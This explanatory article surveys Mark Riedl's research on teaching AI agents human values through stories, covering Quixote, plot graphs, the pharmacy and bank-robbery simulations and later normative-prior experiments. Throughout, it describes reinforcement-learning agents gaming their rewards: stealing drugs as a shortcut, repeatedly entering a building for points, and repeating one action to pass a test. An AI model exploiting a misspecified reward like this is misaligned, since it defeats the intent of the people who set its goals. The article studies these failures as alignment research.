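# Mark Riedl on teaching AI human values through stories

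## Riedl's argument that stories carry human values

Mark Riedl is a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies how machines can understand and tell stories. In their 2016 paper, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, Riedl and his colleague Brent Harrison proposed that an artificial intelligence (AI) could learn how to behave among people by reading the stories they tell. The paper is part of research on value alignment, which they define as an intelligent agent's property of being able to pursue only goals that benefit humans. An agent here is any program or robot that makes some decisions on its own to reach a goal.

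Riedl came to the subject through fiction. According to Georgia Tech, he earned his doctorate at North Carolina State University in 2004, spent three years building narrative-based training systems at the University of Southern California, and moved to Georgia Tech in 2007. In a 2010 paper on narrative planning, he and R. Michael Young described a program that searches for a chain of actions leading from an opening situation to a chosen ending. The program must also find goals that explain why the characters act as they do. Riedl has also worked on computer games and computational creativity. In his Lovelace 2.0 test (2014), a machine must make something, such as a story or a picture, that meets conditions a human judge has set. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave him a Young Faculty Award. William Casebeer, a program manager there, hoped that narratives gathered from large numbers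 of people would help the military turn soldiers' experience into training tools.

According to Georgia Tech's *Mark Riedl*, Riedl is now the Gitesh Ramamurthy Endowed Professor of AI and directs the university's Machine Learning Center. In 2016 he ran the Entertainment Intelligence Lab. Georgia Tech's *Generating Buzz* (2026) lists him as director of both that lab and one with a newer name, Human-Centered AI.

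### A robot at the pharmacy

The proposal concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward, based on criteria the designer chooses. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as it can over time.

Riedl's recurring example of how this goes wrong is an errand, which he describes most clearly in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019). A sick person asks a robot to fetch a prescription drug quickly. The robot goes to the pharmacy, walks behind the counter, takes the drug and comes home. It has robbed the pharmacy, but it has also done what the person asked in the least time and at the least expense.

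An example with invented numbers shows why training would lead to robbery. Suppose the designer gives the robot 100 points for delivering the drug and subtracts one point for each minute and each dollar spent. Robbery takes ten minutes and costs nothing, so it scores 90. Waiting in line and paying takes 25 minutes and 20 dollars, so it scores 55. The robot will learn to rob. The designer can subtract 50 points for theft, which lowers robbery's score to 40, but each such fix leaves another shortcut open. The robot might now push to the front of the line and then pay, finishing in 12 minutes with a score of 68.

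Riedl calls this a commonsense goal failure, which occurs when the agent misses the desired result because the person didn't state part of the goal or of the proper way to reach it. He blames the person. People are used to talking to other people, who already know that one pays for medicine, and they forget that a computer lacks this knowledge. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), a radio interview, Riedl said he also wanted to prevent nonviolent harms, such as insults and cutting in line.

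### From unwritten rules to stories

*Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* argues that a machine should learn values instead of receiving them from a programmer, because nobody can write down everything a robot must not do. As Riedl later put it, a society's rules include more than its laws. For example, no law specifies how close to stand to the next customer.

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which he invented for his science fiction in 1942, are the famous attempt to guide a machine with a few general principles. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human being. In an August 2017 workshop talk, summarized in the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017), Riedl objected that the laws never define "harm", so a robot cannot tell whether the word covers physical injury, psychological injury or both.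 A designer who used the laws would still have to list what counts as harm.

Humanity never wrote a user manual, but it has an enormous stock of stories. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) proposes using a society's collected fiction as a substitute. Some stories exist to teach a value, such as the one in which George Washington confesses to chopping down a cherry tree. Others aim only to entertain, but their heroes still act on the values of their culture, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. Riedl told Science Friday that authors can hardly avoid this. They give their protagonists the conduct they admire, and villains are usually punished for theirs, so a learner should also be able to see which behavior ends badly. Values of this kind are tacit, meaning that people act on them without spelling them out.

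Stories have some advantages over letting a machine watch people at work. They can cover hypothetical situations outside the place where the robot will operate, and they can include a character's thoughts, which an observer normally cannot see. They are also easy to supply, since nearly anyone can tell one without learning to program. In *Designing a Moral Machine*, a magazine article on Riedl and other researchers, Keats reports that the idea draws on a comparison with children, for whom stories serve as "proxy experiences", and that a robot, which has no childhood, could use them to catch up quickly.

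Riedl and Harrison hypothesize that an AI able to read and understand stories can learn the values tacitly held by the culture that produced them. Because texts rarely make their values explicit, Riedl expected that computers would probably need human-level comprehension of narrative to extract them, which no program came near in 2016. *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can infer values that a story leaves unstated. Its method includes checking each story against a list of intended values and adding conversation to express any that are missing, so researchers know which values a model should find. Readers of a novel have no such list and can disagree for generations about which values it promotes.

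An agent can know a culture's values without acting on them. Riedl and Harrison address this by using stories to set the agent's reward, which is higher when it behaves as the characters do. Their system, Quixote, did this for the pharmacy errand.

Riedl wants machines that understand stories to do more than learn values. *Computational Narrative Intelligence* defines narrative intelligence as the ability to craft, tell, understand and respond emotionally to stories, and describes the assistants of the day, such as Apple's Siri, as having an alien sort of intelligence. They often failed because they could not understand what a person was trying to do, or why. A machine that understood narrative might run training scenarios, avoid upsetting people by accident, or explain its own decisions as a sequence of events, including what would have happened if things had been different. The paper treats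 the learning of values, which Riedl calls machine enculturation, as one more use of the same ability. That helps his case somewhat, since the research would be worth doing even if the claim about values failed.

### Strong and weak alignment

The 2016 paper sets a high bar for alignment, which should ensure that an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, cannot adversely affect humans on purpose or by accident. In his later talk to the National Academies workshop, Riedl separated two aims. Strong value alignment would prevent a robot from ever harming people, intentionally or not, which he said seemed nearly impossible. Weak value alignment means building systems that share our values and act in line with them. He thought this aim was reasonable, and his own research pursues it.

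*Creative AI with Mark Riedl & Scientists Support a Nuclear Ban*, a June 2017 interview from the Future of Life Institute, helps explain the retreat. A robot's sensors may be wrong, its behavior may contain some randomness, and its model of the situation may be mistaken. Stories don't fix any of these problems, so a robot with excellent values can still run someone over.

The interview also shows that the weak form is modest. Riedl told the Future of Life Institute that when he speaks of teaching ethics to robots, he mostly means helping them avoid conflict. People developed social conventions to keep out of each other's way, so a robot that does what people normally do will fit in. This partly answers a common objection to learning ethics from data, which is that we can't learn how people ought to behave from a record of how they do behave. If the aim is to get through a pharmacy without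 upsetting the other customers, a record of what customers do is the right evidence. The objection still applies where normal conduct is wrong, because a machine that has learned its culture well will repeat that conduct.

### What stories leave out

Riedl acknowledges in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that stories are imperfect evidence, because people write for other people and skip whatever their readers already know. In some sense every story worth telling is an outlier, which makes patterns hard to detect. A news report of a bank robbery contains the points that set it apart from other bank robberies, so a program that read only such reports would never learn what most bank robberies have in common.

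This is a particular problem for the pharmacy example, because few novelists describe a customer paying for cough syrup, and news stories set in pharmacies are presumably often about crime. Riedl suggests some ways around this. When a story presents an event as unexpected, a reader can infer that the opposite is normal. Children's books and television explain a first day at school or a trip to the doctor in full, and *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) later used a children's comic strip. Researchers can also ask people online to write typical accounts of a chosen situation. Of these methods, only the inference from surprise would work on literature in general, but it needs a program that can already tell what is surprising, and that ability is a good part of the commonsense knowledge the stories were meant to supply.

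*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), by other researchers, objects that typical stories may lack the detail to describe sophisticated behavior such as driving a car. Riedl could answer that the agent can learn to steer in some other way and needs stories only to choose between acceptable and unacceptable courses of action. But steering and choosing acceptable actions are hard to separate in driving, since being considerate to a cyclist means leaving the right number of feet of room.

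Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil, We Should Teach It to Read* pointed out in March 2016 that Robin Hood is both a thief and the hero of his story. Modern fiction is also full of antiheroes. Riedl told Science Friday that such characters are nevertheless a vast minority across everything a society has written, and that machine learning picks out what appears repeatedly. He admitted to the Future of Life Institute that this was a hypothesis, and that his group had not yet done much to verify it.

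The reply is in tension with his remark that every story worth telling is an outlier, though both could be true of different things. Honest heroes may recur across thousands of otherwise unrelated plots, while standing in line is rarely written about. Counting would then recover broad moral themes from literature better than it recovers manners, and the pharmacy robot needs both. Counting also handles Robin Hood by letting other stories outweigh his, which loses the reasons for his actions. His story commends stealing from the rich to help the poor, not theft in general. A reader who follows the reasons learns an exception to a rule, but a program that tallies actions cannot learn it unless it also tracks the circumstances.

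### Who chooses the stories

Bioethicist Jonathan Moreno told Vice that the idea was very sensible and credited Riedl for looking to fiction, where writers experiment with social values. He was less comfortable with how the stories would be selected. He said that who picks them is "a political question", and he saw no way to build such a system without filtering, because its makers have to exercise judgment at every point.

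An essay in Slate the following month raised stronger objections. It criticizes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had suggested that machines could learn approximate human values from people's behavior and from their cultural and media products. The essay does not discuss Riedl, but he relies on the same kind of material. It asks whether a machine should learn about American race relations from *The Birth of a Nation*, a film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. It cites psychologists who found that results from experiments in Western, industrialized, rich and democratic societies do not hold for people elsewhere, and it doubts that supporters of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders would agree on what to teach a machine. It argues that the harder problem is who has the power to make AI obey their values, and that better algorithms will not settle this.

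Slate also draws on the sociologist Harry Collins, who argued in 1990 that every community has tacit knowledge that is difficult or impossible to represent fully in a computer. Riedl starts from nearly the same observation but concludes that, since people cannot state what they know, machines should learn it from what they write. Collins's argument is strongest against the expert systems of that period, whose designers had to put an expert's knowledge into explicit rules. It is weaker against a program that learns from text, because nobody has to state the rules, though whose text the program reads remains an open question.

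Riedl opposed selecting which stories an AI should learn from. He told Vice that anyone who curates them claims to know better than all of society what is right, and that a collection without antiheroes would give a false picture of the society that produced the stories. He wanted to include everything available from a culture, from the Bible and fables to science fiction and fantasy, and argued that the average behavior would emerge with enough examples. He told Science Friday that cherry-picking stories could unintentionally reinforce some behavior. He did not expect one average to suit everybody, and wanted different agents for different societies, perhaps even for subcultures such as the inner city and the countryside.

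Averaging should remove the quirks of individual authors, but it is much less clear that it would remove a prejudice most of them shared. *The Birth of a Nation* was a great popular success in 1915, and the full published output of white Americans in that decade would give a machine plenty of material that agreed with the film. Even a complete collection of published work includes only what people had the means to write down, publish and preserve. Project Gutenberg, the free online library that Riedl mentioned to the Future of Life Institute as a possible source, consists mostly of books old enough to be out of copyright. Building separate agents for separate cultures would also require someone to decide where one culture ends and the next begins. Moreno seems to have the stronger argument here.

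Riedl moved partway toward that view in an August 2017 talk. He said that curated collections were useful for teaching a system common social conventions, though they were hard to make and a bottleneck, and he asked who would decide what an AI sees, reads and learns. This contradicts his earlier position less than it seems to, because in 2016 he objected to selecting material by its moral content, whereas in the talk, according to the National Academies, he used "curated collection" to mean material that someone has selected because it all concerns the same topic.

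Riedl's group chose an errand and asked people to describe it. Riedl told Science Friday that even in very simple stories, people tend to say what should happen, which includes waiting in line, being polite and not stealing.

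## Quixote: from crowdsourced stories to rewards

Quixote turns a set of simple stories about one task into rewards for a reinforcement learning agent. Riedl told Science Friday that the name comes from Cervantes's hero, who reads about medieval knights, adopts their chivalrous values and sets off to live by them. Half of the method comes from an older program, Scheherazade. *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, 2012) introduced that program as a way to produce interactive stories on any topic.

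### Turning stories into a plot graph

Earlier story programs depended on knowledge their designers typed by hand, and describing everyday life takes a lot of it. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, mention a simple model of restaurant behavior with 87 rules and a game about a school prom with more than 5,000. They crowdsourced the knowledge instead, paying anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write short accounts of a situation such as eating at a fast-food restaurant.

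The workers had to write stories simple enough for a program to process. Each sentence had to describe one activity with one verb, and workers could not use conditionals or compound sentences. They also used names that the researchers supplied, so the program didn't have to resolve pronouns such as "she". In a typical restaurant story, John drives there, stands in line, orders, waits for the food, sits down and eats.

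Scheherazade then groups sentences from different stories that describe the same event, and treats each group as one plot event. It compares the sentences' words and grammar, and how far into its story each one appears. Position helps tell similar events apart, since a moviegoer may wait in line for tickets and later for popcorn, and storytellers describe both waits in nearly the same words.

In *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues checked an early version against groups of sentences they had made by hand. They used 30 stories about fast food and 38 about a movie date. With the settings tuned to each set, about 81 percent of the links the program drew between fast-food sentences were correct, and it found about 74 percent of the links it should have drawn. The figures for the movie date were 76 and 61 percent. Those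 stories were longer and contained rare events, such as Sally slapping John, which the program had too few examples to group. The program discards any sentence that fits no group, which removes mistakes but would also remove a courtesy that only one or two people mentioned.

Next the program takes every pair of events and counts which comes first in the stories. If one order is significantly more frequent, it records that order as a rule. It also looks for events that belong to alternative ways of doing the task, by measuring how much the presence of one event in a story reveals about the presence of the other. The result is a plot graph, which Li and Riedl (2015), in *Scheherazade*, define as G = ⟨E, P, M⟩:

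- E is the set of plot events.
- P is the set of precedence relations. The relation x → y means that x must happen at some point before y, though other events may come between them.
- M is the set of mutual exclusions, which are pairs of events that can never occur in the same story.

The program can also mark an event as optional. According to Li and Riedl, the method suits any topic for which a crowd can generally agree on the main events and their order. It therefore works better for customs, such as how to buy medicine, than for moral questions on which people differ. A crowd's stories about whether to report a brother who stole medicine, for example, might not yield a usable graph at all.

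### Turning the graph into rewards

Quixote unfolds the plot graph into a trajectory tree, in which each path from the root to a leaf is one complete acceptable story. For example, a customer might have to visit both the bank and the doctor, in either order, before going to the pharmacy. The graph includes each of these three events once, while the tree has a branch for each order, and both branches end at the pharmacy. Each node in the tree therefore represents an event and the history that led to it.

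The system then adds the agent's place in the tree to the agent's state, the information it uses to choose an action. An agent standing outside the bank now has a record of whether it has already seen the doctor. If its action moves the story to a next event on any branch, the agent receives a reward and moves to that place in the tree. It loses a point for any other action.

Without this record, the agent could collect the same reward forever. Storytellers often mention events that a person can repeat, such as entering a building. If the agent always earned 10 points for entering the bank and lost one for leaving, it would gain nine points on every trip, so its best strategy would be to keep going in and out. The tree prevents this because no branch leads back toward the root, so the agent can earn the reward for each event on a path only once. After the agent enters the bank, the next event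 might be withdrawing money, and entering again would lose it a point.

The agent uses reinforcement learning to fill in what the storytellers left out. They have never seen the simulated world and can't say how many steps to take between the bank and the pharmacy, so the agent learns by trial and error how to get from one event to the next. This makes training longer, because the number of states grows in proportion to the number of places in the tree. Harrison and Riedl accept the longer training, since Quixote should need to train only once for each environment.

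### Pharmacy World

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tried the rewards in a simulation of the pharmacy errand. Pharmacy World is a grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent can walk, enter and leave buildings, and get things by asking for them or stealing them. It can buy a weak drug with money alone, but a strong drug also requires a prescription. To get a prescription, the agent must be examined at the clinic or the doctor's office, and each examination fails a quarter of the time. The errand ends when the agent reaches home with either drug, though the strong one is preferred.

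Harrison and Riedl drew the 13-event plot graph for this experiment themselves, rather than building it from crowdsourced stories, and matched it to the simulation by hand. The graph generates 213 stories, which form a tree of 827 nodes. The experiment therefore tests only the second half of the method, from the graph to the agent's behavior.

The reward for an event depends on how many of the stories contain it:

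reward = 10 × (stories containing the event ÷ all stories)

Everything else earns −1. The weighting is based on the idea that storytellers will more often include the events that matter to the outcome. Harrison and Riedl chose the base value of 10 because it worked, and they warn that it probably suits only this environment.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that every story includes leaving the house and going home, 90 percent include withdrawing money, 60 percent include getting a prescription and 50 percent include buying the strong drug. Those events earn 10, 10, 9, 6 and 5 points, or 40 in all. If the agent also needs 25 other steps, each of which loses a point, the honest trip scores 15. A thief earns 10 points for leaving the house but then takes, say, 12 steps that advance no story, including the theft and the walk home, and scores −2, so the agent learns to pay. But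 the scheme gives little reward for manners that most people follow and few mention. If only 5 percent of the stories mention thanking the pharmacist, doing so earns half a point, and the agent will skip it if it requires even one extra step.

Harrison and Riedl trained the agent by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step the agent updates its estimate:

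Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The researchers set α to 0.5, which moves the old estimate halfway toward the new evidence, and γ to 1, which counts later rewards in full. The agent trained for 200,000 attempts at the errand, acting mostly at random at first and less so as training went on.

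It learned one policy, which produces three routes depending on the examinations:

- If the first examination succeeds, the agent gets its prescription at the clinic, withdraws money at the bank, buys the strong drug and goes home.
- If the clinic's examination fails, the agent still goes to the bank, then tries the doctor's office. If it gets a prescription there, it buys the strong drug and goes home.
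- If both examinations fail, it buys the weak drug and goes home.

All three routes match stories in the plot graph, and none involves theft. The agent gets the weak drug about one time in 16, by the stated odds. Harrison and Riedl expected an agent rewarded only for bringing back the strong drug to steal it, but they did not report training one for comparison.

The simulation also makes the test easier by always leaving the agent an honest way to finish. Harrison and Riedl included the weak drug because, without it, an agent that failed to get a prescription could finish only by stealing. The experiment shows that the rewards can make an agent choose a longer honest route over a shorter dishonest one, which was the problem in Riedl's original example. It doesn't test what the agent does when it must either steal or fail.

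### Robbery World

A second study, Harrison and Riedl's *Learning From Stories* (2016), supplied the missing first half. It used 60 stories that crowd workers had written about a bank robbery, with John as the robber and Sally as the teller. In the simulation, Robbery World, a single learned policy controls John, Sally and the police, choosing one of 97 actions at a time. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money or is arrested or killed.

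Harrison and Riedl first trained agents without stories. When they rewarded any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he had taken anything. When they rewarded John's escape with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with Sally. Both solutions are efficient, but neither resembles a robbery the crowd had described. This comparison, which Pharmacy World lacked, shows that an agent rewarded only for the outcome takes the sort of shortcut Riedl worried about.

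After Scheherazade's method had cleaned the 60 stories, they yielded about 350,000 plots, mostly the same events in slightly different orders. Quixote then had to work out which of the 97 actions corresponded to which plot event. It did this with word2vec, a technique that represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, so that words people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. The system adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, does the same for the written label of an action, and measures the cosine of the angle between the two sums. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction. For an event E that contains n sentences, the similarity to an action A is the average:

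sim(E, A) = (1/n) Σ cos(e, A), summed over the sentences e in E

For instance, if an event's three sentences score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 against the action of showing Sally the gun, the event scores 0.8. An action counts as a match when its score is above a threshold the researchers choose. If an event matches no action, Quixote deletes it from every plot. An action that advances the story earns 2 points multiplied by the similarity, and every other action loses one point. The reward in this study therefore depends on how well the words match, not on how common the event is.

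Adding word vectors is a crude way to represent a sentence because the sum ignores word order. "John gives Sally money" and "Sally gives John money" get the same vector, which is a problem in a simulation of a bank robbery, where it matters who gives money to whom.

Harrison and Riedl first matched events to actions by hand, and the agent acted out a plot from the collection. They then let Quixote do the matching at three thresholds:

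| Threshold | Plots remaining | Tree nodes | Learned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery with no police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Close to the result with hand matching |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John keeps showing Sally the gun |

At 0.8 the police disappeared because the system found no actions to match the events that involved them. At 0.7 it missed two events, Sally taking money from the register and the police arriving, but the agent learned to perform both anyway. Presumably it had to, since Sally can't hand over the money until she takes it from the register. This is good evidence that trial and error can fill a gap in the stories, at least when a later event depends on the missing one.

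At 0.6 the system accepted poor matches. No action in Robbery World reasonably matches "John sees Sally", but showing her the gun scored high enough to count as that event and many others. The tree prevents the agent from being rewarded twice for the same event, but not from using one action for a series of different events, so John advanced the plot by showing the gun again and again. Harrison and Riedl concede that most people would probably find this unnatural, although it passes their test.

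Their test is consistency, meaning that the agent's best sequence of actions corresponds to a plot in the collection used for training. All the agents trained on stories passed. But the collection changes with the threshold, so the agent at 0.8 only had to match one of three plots, none of which still included the police. Passing shows that the rewards steer the agent toward the remaining plots, but it is little evidence that those plots still resemble what the crowd wrote or that a person watching would find the behavior reasonable.

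### Preferring not to steal

Consistency with the stories is also morally neutral. The method that produced a paying customer in Pharmacy World produced a conventional bank robber in Robbery World, because the researchers had asked the crowd how a robbery would go. According to the university's announcement of *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, Quixote learns that it will be rewarded for acting like the protagonist, who in the robbery stories is John, the robber. Li and Riedl's published bank robbery graph even includes an event in which John waits in line. The method preserved the crowd's knowledge of how people behave in banks, but the person who set the topic had already decided that there would be a robbery.

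In a comment quoted in a post on the forum LessWrong, *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" and that it "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories. The rewards in Pharmacy World support his description. The agent loses one point for theft, the same as for a step in the wrong direction. It avoids stealing because it would give up a larger reward by leaving the story.

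A preference of this kind can be outweighed. In the invented example above, the honest trip scored 15 and the theft −2. If the bank is far enough away to add 20 steps, the honest trip scores −5, so stealing scores higher. Harrison and Riedl present this flexibility as an advantage because it allows the agent to leave the plot graph "in extreme situations". Leaving would sometimes be right, since a robot shouldn't stand in line while the building burns. But the agent can tell a fire from a long walk only by how each affects its score. Once it has left the story, it also has no reason to choose the milder offense, because every action outside the story carries the same penalty.

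The preference also wouldn't carry over to another errand, because it attaches to places in one tree. An agent trained on pharmacy stories would have learned nothing about stealing groceries, while a person who knows that theft is wrong doesn't need a separate lesson for each shop. Riedl told Science Friday that the agents could do only one thing at a time. In the university's announcement, he recommended the technique for robots with a limited purpose and called it a primitive first step toward general moral reasoning. A reliable preference might be enough for a robot that only fetches prescriptions.

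Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2017 that an ethical system needs to represent norms explicitly. Their main target was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches behavior and infers the reward that would explain it. Harrison and Riedl distinguish their approach from this because they use stories to mark out a range of acceptable behavior and let the agent choose within it. Quixote also escapes part of the criticism because a person can read a plot graph and correct it. But the objection seems right about prohibitions, since nothing in E, P or M represents one. The pharmacy graph includes neither stealing nor stopping for a glass of water, so the agent treats the two alike.

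*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a hybrid remedy, in which the agent maximizes its reward only over the actions that best satisfy its norms. In Pharmacy World, such an agent would rule out theft before comparing scores whenever an honest action was available, so it would not steal just because the bank was far away. Somebody would still have to write the norms, and Riedl's argument starts from the premise that nobody can write them all. But a short list covering theft and violence might still be worth having, with stories used to teach the agent manners.

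The same paper's objection that stories lack the detail needed for driving looks somewhat different given how Quixote's rewards work. Quixote can fill gaps, as the agent did at the 0.7 threshold, but it loses a point for every extra step, so it fills them in the quickest way it can find. That is harmless on an empty grid, but in the bank robbery graph "John drives to bank" is a single event, and nearly everything that matters to other people on the road happens during it.

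Riedl calls the technique a proof of concept that machines may be able to learn a society's values from a collection of stories. That is fair for the mechanism, which did turn stories into behavior. The evidence about values is thinner, because neither study shows an agent learning to behave well from stories that ordinary people wrote. The agent behaves well in Pharmacy World, but only Robbery World used crowdsourced stories, and its agent does not behave well.

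## Later experiments with comics, text games and human judges

Quixote needed a new plot graph for every task and penalized theft no more heavily than a wrong turn. In 2019 Riedl's group turned to a more general tool, a program that takes a description of any action and classifies the action as normative or not, where normative means in line with what a society expects of its members. The group calls such a model a normative prior. Researchers could train it once and then use it to guide agents on many tasks.

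### Goofus and Gallant

The judge needed labeled examples of good and bad conduct, which came from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. In everyday situations, Gallant behaves as children should and Goofus does not, so the boy's name serves as the label and researchers don't have to pay anyone to supply one. The strip also makes explicit the ordinary manners that novelists leave out. However, its makers chose its contents for their moral lessons, a kind of selection Riedl had argued against in 2016.

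In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier and colleagues trained several models to tell the two kinds of behavior apart. These included BERT and XLNet, language models already trained on large amounts of general text. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy reached 90 percent on the comic, and 83 and 85 percent on two quite different collections of text.

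Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) later released the group's material in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, which contains 1,387 texts from strips that ran between 1995 and 2017, along with 819 images. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a model could not simply learn to associate "Goofus" with bad behavior. After training on 832 of the texts, BERT classified 94 percent of the rest correctly. A program that detects positive and negative sentiment scored only 62 percent, which is good evidence that BERT was not relying only on Gallant's sentences sounding more positive.

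The 94 percent figure may still overstate how well the method works. When the researchers used only the texts that came with images, BERT's accuracy fell to 73 percent, while a model that also used the images reached 77 percent. The training set had shrunk by only 177 texts, so the score probably depends heavily on which strips are in the test. Some panels are also hard to place in either of two categories, such as one in which a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke his camera, and apologizes.

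Identifying the principle involved proved much harder than spotting bad behavior. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) had annotators describe in their own words the principle that each comic upheld or violated, then grouped the answers into 13 principles, such as patience, politeness and cleanliness. Their best model picked the right principle 32 percent of the time. People who read descriptions of 13 of the comics picked the right one 14 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for random guessing.

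Answers were scored against those of other annotators, so the low scores may mean only that most panels illustrate several principles at once. The 2025 corpus allows for this by listing two principles for each illustrated panel. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposed the principles, and human reviewers agreed with at least one in 93 percent of a sample of 100. A model trained on these labels matched one of the two 75 percent of the time. People's difficulty with the task fits Riedl's view that values are tacit. It also means that a machine trained on their judgments may be able to classify an action as wrong without being able to give the reason.

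### Two rewards in three text games

To test whether the judge could guide an agent, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues built three text games, simulated worlds that an agent perceives and acts in through written language. Text games suit this research because the judge can assess every action as a sentence, and because researchers can stage social situations that would be hard to build in a grid or with a robot. The agents did not have to read well, since they could recognize each location by name and choose from a list of possible actions.

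Each agent could draw on two signals. The game supplied a task reward, for example for stamping a form. The judge supplied two scores for every action, L_norm for its belief that the action was normative and L_non for its belief that it was not. Two of the agents used these scores to change the reward:

- One received the task reward × L_norm.
- The other received the task reward × (L_norm − L_non), so an action that the judge disliked could lose it points.

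A third agent used policy shaping, which leaves the reward alone and changes the choice of action. The agent gives each possible action *a* a score, L_a, based on what it has learned about the task. Before it chooses, it adjusts the score:

L′_a = L_a × (L_norm − L_non)

In Clerk World, a simulated post office, the two signals conflict. The agent earns points for stamping forms, and each time it helps a customer it forfeits the points for one form. Suppose it is holding a form when a customer needs help, and it scores stamping at 3 and helping at 1. With the standard conversion from scores to probabilities, it would stamp about 88 percent of the time. Suppose also that L_norm exceeds L_non by 0.5 for stamping and by 2 for helping. Multiplying each score by its difference gives 1.5 for stamping and 2 for helping, so the agent helps the customer about 62 percent of the time.

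Changing the reward would not have the same effect, because helping earns no task reward, and zero multiplied by the judge's approval is still zero. But as the formula stands, policy shaping could favor an action that both the agent and the judge reject, because multiplying the agent's negative score by the judge's negative score gives a positive product.

In Clerk World, only the policy-shaping agent helped people much, but doing so reduced its task score to about 40 percent of the highest the researchers observed. An agent trained on the task reward alone learned not to help, and the two agents with altered rewards almost never helped.

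Superhero World offers a violent way to stop a bank robbery and a longer, peaceful one. The ordinary agent favored violence because it was quicker. Both agents with altered rewards took the peaceful route almost exclusively, while the policy-shaping agent favored it less consistently. As in the pharmacy problem, the shortcut was the bad option, and a model trained on a children's comic helped agents avoid it in a setting the comic never covered.

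In Playground World, where a child gets ready for a team game, good manners are optional and carry no penalty. About 40 percent of the actions taken by the policy-shaping agent and one of the agents with altered rewards were ones the researchers counted as normative. The multiplied reward does not explain the altered-reward agent's result, since optional kindness earns no task reward here either.

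No outside raters judged the agents, although the paper describes their behavior as "perceived as being more normative". Fifty crowd workers wrote the phrases that described each action to the judge, and the researchers decided which actions counted as normative. In Playground World and Clerk World, they counted every action that was neither on the shortest path to finishing nor a cause of failure. Taken literally, that would include annoying one's teammates in Playground World, which the judge on average rated as more normative than not.

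The judge's other scores are just as uneven. It rated asking an informant for information only slightly above beating him, and it rated shooting the robbers as more strongly normative than getting them to surrender. It rated walking south as a worse violation of norms than beating the informant. These scores are averages over different wordings, and the wording mattered a lot. When the researchers tested three sets of phrases separately in Superhero World, two led the agent to strongly prefer peaceful actions, while the third led it to mix peaceful and violent ones. The judge's 94 percent accuracy on the comic is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. An agent in training tries many actions many times, so it has many chances to find those the judge misrates.

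### Learning from one example story

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Story Shaping*, went back to using stories about a particular task, but needed only one. Their program converts the story into a knowledge graph, a set of facts in the form ⟨subject, relation, object⟩. For example, "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes ⟨you, drink, coffee⟩ and ⟨you, in, kitchen⟩. The agent builds a second graph of the game world as it plays, and earns extra reward whenever a new fact in that graph matches one from the story:

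r′ = r + α × r_story + β × r_explore

Here r is the game's own score, r_story is proportional to the number of new matches, and r_explore rewards the agent for discovering facts of any kind. The researchers choose α and β to set how much each bonus counts. Unlike a plot graph, the story's graph does not record the order of events, so the agent learns the necessary order by trial and error. It can ignore anything in the story that the game doesn't contain.

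Peng and colleagues tried this on three games about daily life. In *9:05*, an existing game, a man wakes up and has to go to work. He can leave at once or shower and eat first, and the example story includes a shower and a Pop-Tart. The other two games involve buying clothes and getting medicine. Peng and colleagues compared Q\*BERT, a strong text-game agent of the time, with and without the story reward. Both versions won 100 percent of trials in the first two games and 95 percent in the third.

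| Game | Average steps, with story / without | Commonsense score, with story / without | Raters preferring agent with story / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | 16.3 / 7.25 | 3.9 / 0.4 (of 4) | 64% / 9% |
| Shopping | 12.35 / 6.3 | 3.7 / 0.9 (of 4) | 67% / 8% |
| See Doctor | 19.15 / 14.3 | 6.7 / 0.7 (of 8) | 54% / 23% |

The commonsense scores are nearly circular. In *9:05*, the agent gets two points for the shower and two for the Pop-Tart, the same actions set out for it in the story. The human ratings are better evidence. Raters read transcripts from both agents and chose the one that showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms, and their preference was statistically significant in the first two games. But the study had only 30 participants, with at least ten judging each game. Raters were roughly evenly split on whether they could understand the agent's reasons, and some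 found the shorter transcripts easier to follow.

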